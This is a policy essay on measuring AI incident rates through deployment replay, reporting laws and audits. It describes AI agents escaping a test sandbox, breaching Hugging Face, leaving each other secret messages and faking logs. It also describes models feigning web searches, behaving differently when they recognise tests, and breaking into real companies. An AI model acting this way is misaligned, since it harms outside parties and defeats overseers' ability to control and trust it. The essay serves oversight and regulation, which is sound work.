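A developer can reuse real prompts instead of inventing new ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took random ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next response, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad responses to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, then checked the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic.

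The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. The forecast got the direction of change right 84% of the time for misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. The forecast scored 92% on the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before and scored 54%. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

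For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecast did better than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, it did better in 8. This is a reasonable result for a method meant to detect change, but it also shows that a simple baseline can do well when successive models are alike.

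The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

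All these rates are far above those that matter for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest adding importance sampling, which would help if they knew which conversations to oversample.

Outsiders can't usually replay private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. An independent auditor could still get a rough estimate for common kinds of misbehaviour without the company's logs.

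### When the test differs from use

Changes in conversations over time had surprisingly little effect on OpenAI's forecasts, as the 2.5-fold figure shows, but they could matter much more for rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases. Suppose one conversation in a million comes from a new kind of attacker who succeeds half the time. A replay of last month's conversations would include none of these attacks, but at a billion conversations a day, 500 would succeed daily.

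Many harms also depend on what happens after the model responds. A test can estimate how often a chatbot gives useful instructions for making a weapon. Estimating the rate of attacks also requires the probability that the person intends to use the instructions, can obtain the materials and escapes notice. Rerunning the chatbot can't measure any of these. OpenAI's replay stops after one response, so it also leaves out how users react and what the model does next.

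A realistic test of an AI agent that can act on other systems can itself cause harm. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools that OpenAI's coding agent uses, and gave it copies of the code and records of earlier tool responses. When GPT-5.4 tried to tell simulated runs from real ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the code and records, GPT-5.4 made this mistake 11.6% of the time. It is harder to make a simulation this realistic when the harm depends on people or institutions outside the computer.

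Using a grader also requires knowing which behaviour to look for. OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. The researchers later found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. They put the limit of detection for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 per 100,000. In the GPT-5.4 replay, calculator hacking occurred only 1.7 times per 100,000, so the search might well have missed it if it had first appeared in that model.

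### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests by obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

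Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the alignment test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure. This is one of the strongest arguments for replaying real conversations, although a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

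A model's ability to recognise tests could badly distort an estimated failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, the measured failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the rate in real conversations is about 95 times higher. Running more of the same tests would increase the developer's confidence in the estimate without correcting the error.

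Tests can also overestimate the failure rate. In the PyPI attack, Anthropic's model published malicious software partly because it had concluded that everything was a simulation. A model that is more reckless in tests would fail more often in them than in ordinary use, though not more often than when it mistakes reality for a test. Because tests can err in either direction, a developer can't correct for the error by multiplying every test result by the same factor.

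### Combining incidents and tests

Incidents can show testers which situations they have overlooked. In the importance-sampling example, one reported crash into debris would be enough to tell the engineer to add debris to the simulation. It would not matter that most such crashes went unreported, because the engineer would get the crash probability from the simulation and the frequency of debris from road-maintenance records. The total failure rate is then

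failure rate = Σ (frequency of each situation × probability of failure in it).

The blackout that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco could be the basis for such a test. Suppose the city has a major power cut every five years on average, and the fleet blocks important intersections in 20 of 100 realistic simulations of one. The fleet would then be expected to block important intersections this way about once every 25 years. Counting past incidents could not give that estimate after a single event, and ordinary driving tests would probably never have included a blackout. Each simulation would have to include the whole fleet, because the danger comes from many cars stopping at once.

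Later incidents can test the estimate. If the fleet blocks the city again within two years, the estimate becomes doubtful, because it implied only about an 8% chance of that. If the cause is a situation missing from the list, such as a failed mobile network, the sum was too low, and the engineers should add that situation to the simulations. For catastrophes, this correction may come too late, so testers also need scenarios from near misses and from experts who try to imagine failures that have not happened.

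## What reporting laws would have to collect

AI developers hold much of what public databases lack, such as logs of what their models did and figures on how often people used them. A reporting law can require companies to report some of this. But lawmakers have mostly written these laws to alert officials to emergencies, and a law can do that well while producing too few records to estimate how often a harm occurs.

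### What the current rules require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). The Article 55 duty began in August 2025, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Article 73 was also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

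In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. It has to be one of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
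- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. These count even if they affect nobody outside the company. The agencies define near misses separately and accept reports of both near misses and control incidents.

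| Regime | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | Near misses | Exposure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Not on their own | No | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No | No | No routine publication |
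| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Some deception only | No | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same as California's | 72 hours in New York | Some deception only | No | Annual report by a state office in New York |
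| Federal practices | Developers that volunteer | Control incident | None binding | Yes | None specified | Reports go to the agencies |

None of the laws requires companies to report their total number of conversations or agent runs along with their incidents. Even if every company complied, the reports would therefore lack the denominator needed to calculate incident rates.

### What a high threshold costs

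A high reporting threshold makes changes in the rate of harm very slow to detect. Suppose AI causes 200 losses a year above $1 million, with a tail index of 1, so that raising the threshold tenfold leaves a tenth as many events. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate between two periods of equal length, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an analyst needs about 19 events in the first period and 39 in the second.

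| Reporting threshold | Events a year | Length of the first period |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 200 | 5 weeks |
| $10 million | 20 | 1 year |
| $100 million | 2 | 10 years |
| $1 billion | 0.2 | 97 years |

Officials would also struggle to tell whether companies were obeying the law. If reportable events averaged 0.2 a year, the chance of a year without reports would be 82% if every company complied and 100% if none did, so such a year would be almost no evidence either way.

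California has no official total yet of reports filed in the first year of its reporting law, because its emergency services office does not have to produce its first annual summary until January 2027. In August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The EU does not routinely publish totals, and outsiders learn about filings there mainly from journalists.

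### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its involvement five days later.

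An official from California's emergency services office told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so deception was the only category that might have applied. Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, mainly because a breach with little financial damage is far less severe than an event that kills 50 people. They also noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

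Later that August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported from their own investigation that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes deception much more plausible, but the finding came after the official's statement, and only because OpenAI had given the groups access. If officials can't investigate until they receive a report, they will often miss incidents that only an investigation would show to be reportable.

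OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, but if a breach involved only unreleased models, it would be harder to determine whether it had to be reported.

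Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no report on two other incidents. In one, its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, and independent researchers allege that the agents looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI says it could not confirm this. In the other, agents used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts there. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, so OpenAI may not have broken the law. If companies can reasonably disagree about what to report, their incident counts are not comparable.

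A notification may also contain too little information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site in May, nearly two months before the main breach. A duty to report near misses might have alerted officials then, but they could not have estimated from that one case how often probing leads to a breach.

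### A minimum design

A law meant to support estimates of incident rates has to provide for the count, the exposure and the reporting probability.

A reporting law's definition of an incident determines which of this year's events would count. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's proposal to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face breach but probably not an episode Hoefer describes, in which an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The federal definition would probably include both.

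For measuring a trend, keeping the same definition of a reportable incident matters more than which definition lawmakers choose. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to change the scope as they learn which events matter. This is reasonable, but for a year after a change, companies should report under both the old and new definitions so that analysts can measure how much of any rise in reports comes from the change.

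*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The Hugging Face breach could count as one attack, five compromised platforms or about 700 participating agents. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries that stem from it: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Regulators can avoid having to settle on one correct unit by giving each event a unique identifier, shared by the developer, the victim and every agency involved, and recording the numbers of runs, organisations and people under it.

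Reporting laws would have to cover internal use, including tests. A law limited to products on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face breach or Anthropic's break-ins, which all happened during tests. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, California requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These assessments don't have to include a count of incidents.

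**Exposure.** Companies should report the amount of use separately for each kind of use, because a single total can be misleading. In this invented example, agents become 50% more dangerous both in cyber tests and in customers' hands:

| Kind of use | Runs, year 1 | Incidents | Per million runs | Runs, year 2 | Incidents | Per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | 2 million | 80 | 40 | 2 million | 120 | 60 |
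| Customers | 1 billion | 20 | 0.02 | 3 billion | 90 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.002 billion | 100 | 0.10 | 3.002 billion | 210 | 0.07 |

The overall rate falls by 30%, because customers' use is much safer per run and makes up a larger share in the second year.

Companies should report near misses, which are events in which a safeguard worked. If a monitor stopped 490 of 500 attempts to leave a test environment, its failure rate is about 2%. They should also record which other safeguards each of the remaining ten attempts got past, to reveal any shared weakness.

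A minimum retention period of a few years for logs would cover long delays in finding incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth break-in, and could not have found it if it had deleted its logs after six. The logs also need protection from the models themselves, because OpenAI's agents faked some of theirs. The federal practices recommend tamper-resistant logs.

### Auditing the reports

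A company can count its runs but not the incidents it fails to notice, and it may prefer not to report some that it does notice. Only an outside audit can provide a credible estimate of the probability that an incident is reported.

Suppose auditors search a random sample of developers' logs without knowing what the developers have reported. They find 100 reportable events, of which the developers had reported 30. The estimated reporting probability is 30%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 40%. If the regulator received 240 reports that year, the estimated number of events is

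240 / 0.30 = 800,

and the interval runs from 240/0.40 to 240/0.22, or about 600 to 1,100. Chance variation in the number of reports would widen this only slightly.

If companies report 240 events, and 30 of the 100 events found in an audit are among them, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 240 × 100/30 = 800 events. The audit serves as the second list. An audit of randomly chosen logs is independent of the companies' reports, unlike a second news database. It would not be independent if auditors took their 100 events from newspapers, because companies are more likely to report events already in the news.

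The reporting probability should be estimated separately for serious and minor events. The same audit might look like this:

| Severity | Found by auditors | Already reported | Share | All reports that year | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 10 | 9 | 90% | 72 | 80 |
| Minor | 90 | 21 | 23% | 168 | 720 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | 240 | 800 |

Dividing the 72 serious reports by the overall share of 30% would give 240 serious events, three times too many. The share for serious events is also uncertain, since nine out of ten is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Auditors would want to oversample the logs likely to contain serious events, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

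Finding 100 events would be hard. In Anthropic's first review, one run in 23,500 involved a break-in. At that rate, auditors would have to examine more than 2 million runs. They could use an automatic filter, as Anthropic did in its wider search, but would then have to check what the filter missed. Anthropic's filter left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If auditors read 10,000 of these at random and found nothing, the upper bound on the rate of missed incidents would be 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 140,000 missed incidents. Lowering that number to 100 would require reading about 14 million transcripts. AI reviewers could do this, since Claude reviewed 9.2 million in the original search, but a reviewer from the same developer may have the same blind spots as the model it is checking.

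OpenAI's record with the EU shows why a few known cases can't replace an audit. It reported one of the three incidents that Euractiv describes. Even if all three were reportable and had been randomly sampled from such incidents, the 95% interval for its reporting probability would run from about 1% to 91%.

None of the current laws requires random audits of this kind. SB 53 once included independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed them to address opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and the auditors could also sample logs.

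### Lessons from aviation, medicine and cars

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on several other industries' decades of experience with incident reports to argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. The record of such systems suggests that each kind of report is useful for answering a different question.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and close calls. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, so people have good reason to explain candidly what went wrong. This makes the reports an excellent source on causes. However, nobody knows what share of close calls people report, so the reports are a poor basis for estimating rates, and NASA warns against using them to infer how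 common a problem is.

The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects, but its database doesn't include the number of people who took each drug. Analysts instead compare reports about different drugs. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% for other drugs, the ratio of 5 is a signal worth investigating, but it doesn't give a patient's chance of liver damage. An AI regulator could use the same method to notice that reports about one model involve deception unusually often, although publicity about a single case could also produce such a signal.

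Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first release on driver assistance listed 392 crashes over about ten months, of which 273 involved Teslas. The mandate produced the first national list of such crashes, but the counts did not show that Teslas were more dangerous. They were not adjusted for miles driven, and Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains.

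### Proposals and objections

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data companies must preserve, more reliable ways to identify the agent responsible, and checks that developers fix what went wrong. These measures would help a lot to explain how failures happen. But they would not be enough to estimate a rate, because none of the brief's seven recommendations is to collect exposure figures or audit a random sample of logs. Investigations of serious incidents can't be used to estimate the reporting probability, because they only cover incidents that investigators already know about.

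The risk of being sued gives companies an obvious reason to resist wider reporting. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what failed and what the company knew at the time. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Three months earlier, a state official had said the company did not have to report the breach.

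GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal. The European Commission has taken a smaller step by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A safe harbour could cover the report itself while leaving victims free to sue over the harm. This seems a good compromise, but if it made incidents more likely to be reported, the count would rise even if incidents were no more frequent. Regulators should therefore audit reporting both before and after the safe harbour starts.

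Secrecy is a weaker objection to collecting statistics than to publishing full reports, because counts by month, severity and kind of use don't reveal a software flaw or a model's design. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law and told officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other agencies. There are so few frontier developers that even totals could reveal how much customers use a particular company's models, so access to some exposure figures might have to be limited to regulators and approved researchers.

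Reporting could be a considerable burden. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* refers to one account of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading developers. Nobody needs a detailed report on each. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response, which would also suit statisticians. A company could submit a table of minor events every quarter, investigate a random 1% of them in depth, and write full reports only on serious events. It would have to submit the table even if it had found nothing, so that regulators could distinguish a quarter without incidents from a missing report.

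The most difficult objection is that companies may have an incentive not to look for incidents. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and may appear more dangerous as a result. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this. OpenAI published six reports on behaviour seen over six months with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, but it chose which cases to include, so six is not an estimate of how many there were.

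IAPS proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving out of its first reports to NHTSA that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. But penalties work only if someone can discover the omission, and in that case there was video. Companies should also report how many logs they searched and how often their method misses incidents planted as a test. A company with 50 reported incidents and a 90% detection rate would then correctly look safer than one of the same size with 20 reported incidents and a 10% detection rate.

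### Gaps that remain

A law can't make developers report what they can't see. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, leaving no logs with the developer. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang recommend extending reporting duties to the businesses that adapt and deploy models. This would help with legitimate users but not with criminals, who will not file reports.

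Even complete logs record only part of what happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, noticed and reported 38.3% of incidents. Other failures may go unnoticed. If a chatbot's bad medical advice leads to a death a month later, the log may contain only an ordinary-looking conversation. Auditors reading that log would miss the harm just as the company did, so they would overestimate the probability that an incident gets reported. Linking the conversation to the death would require medical records and the user's identity, which most people would not want an AI company or a regulator to combine routinely.

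A law also cannot shorten the wait for evidence about catastrophes. Even with perfect reporting and no disputes over definitions, a year without a catastrophe would still leave an upper bound of 3 catastrophes a year.
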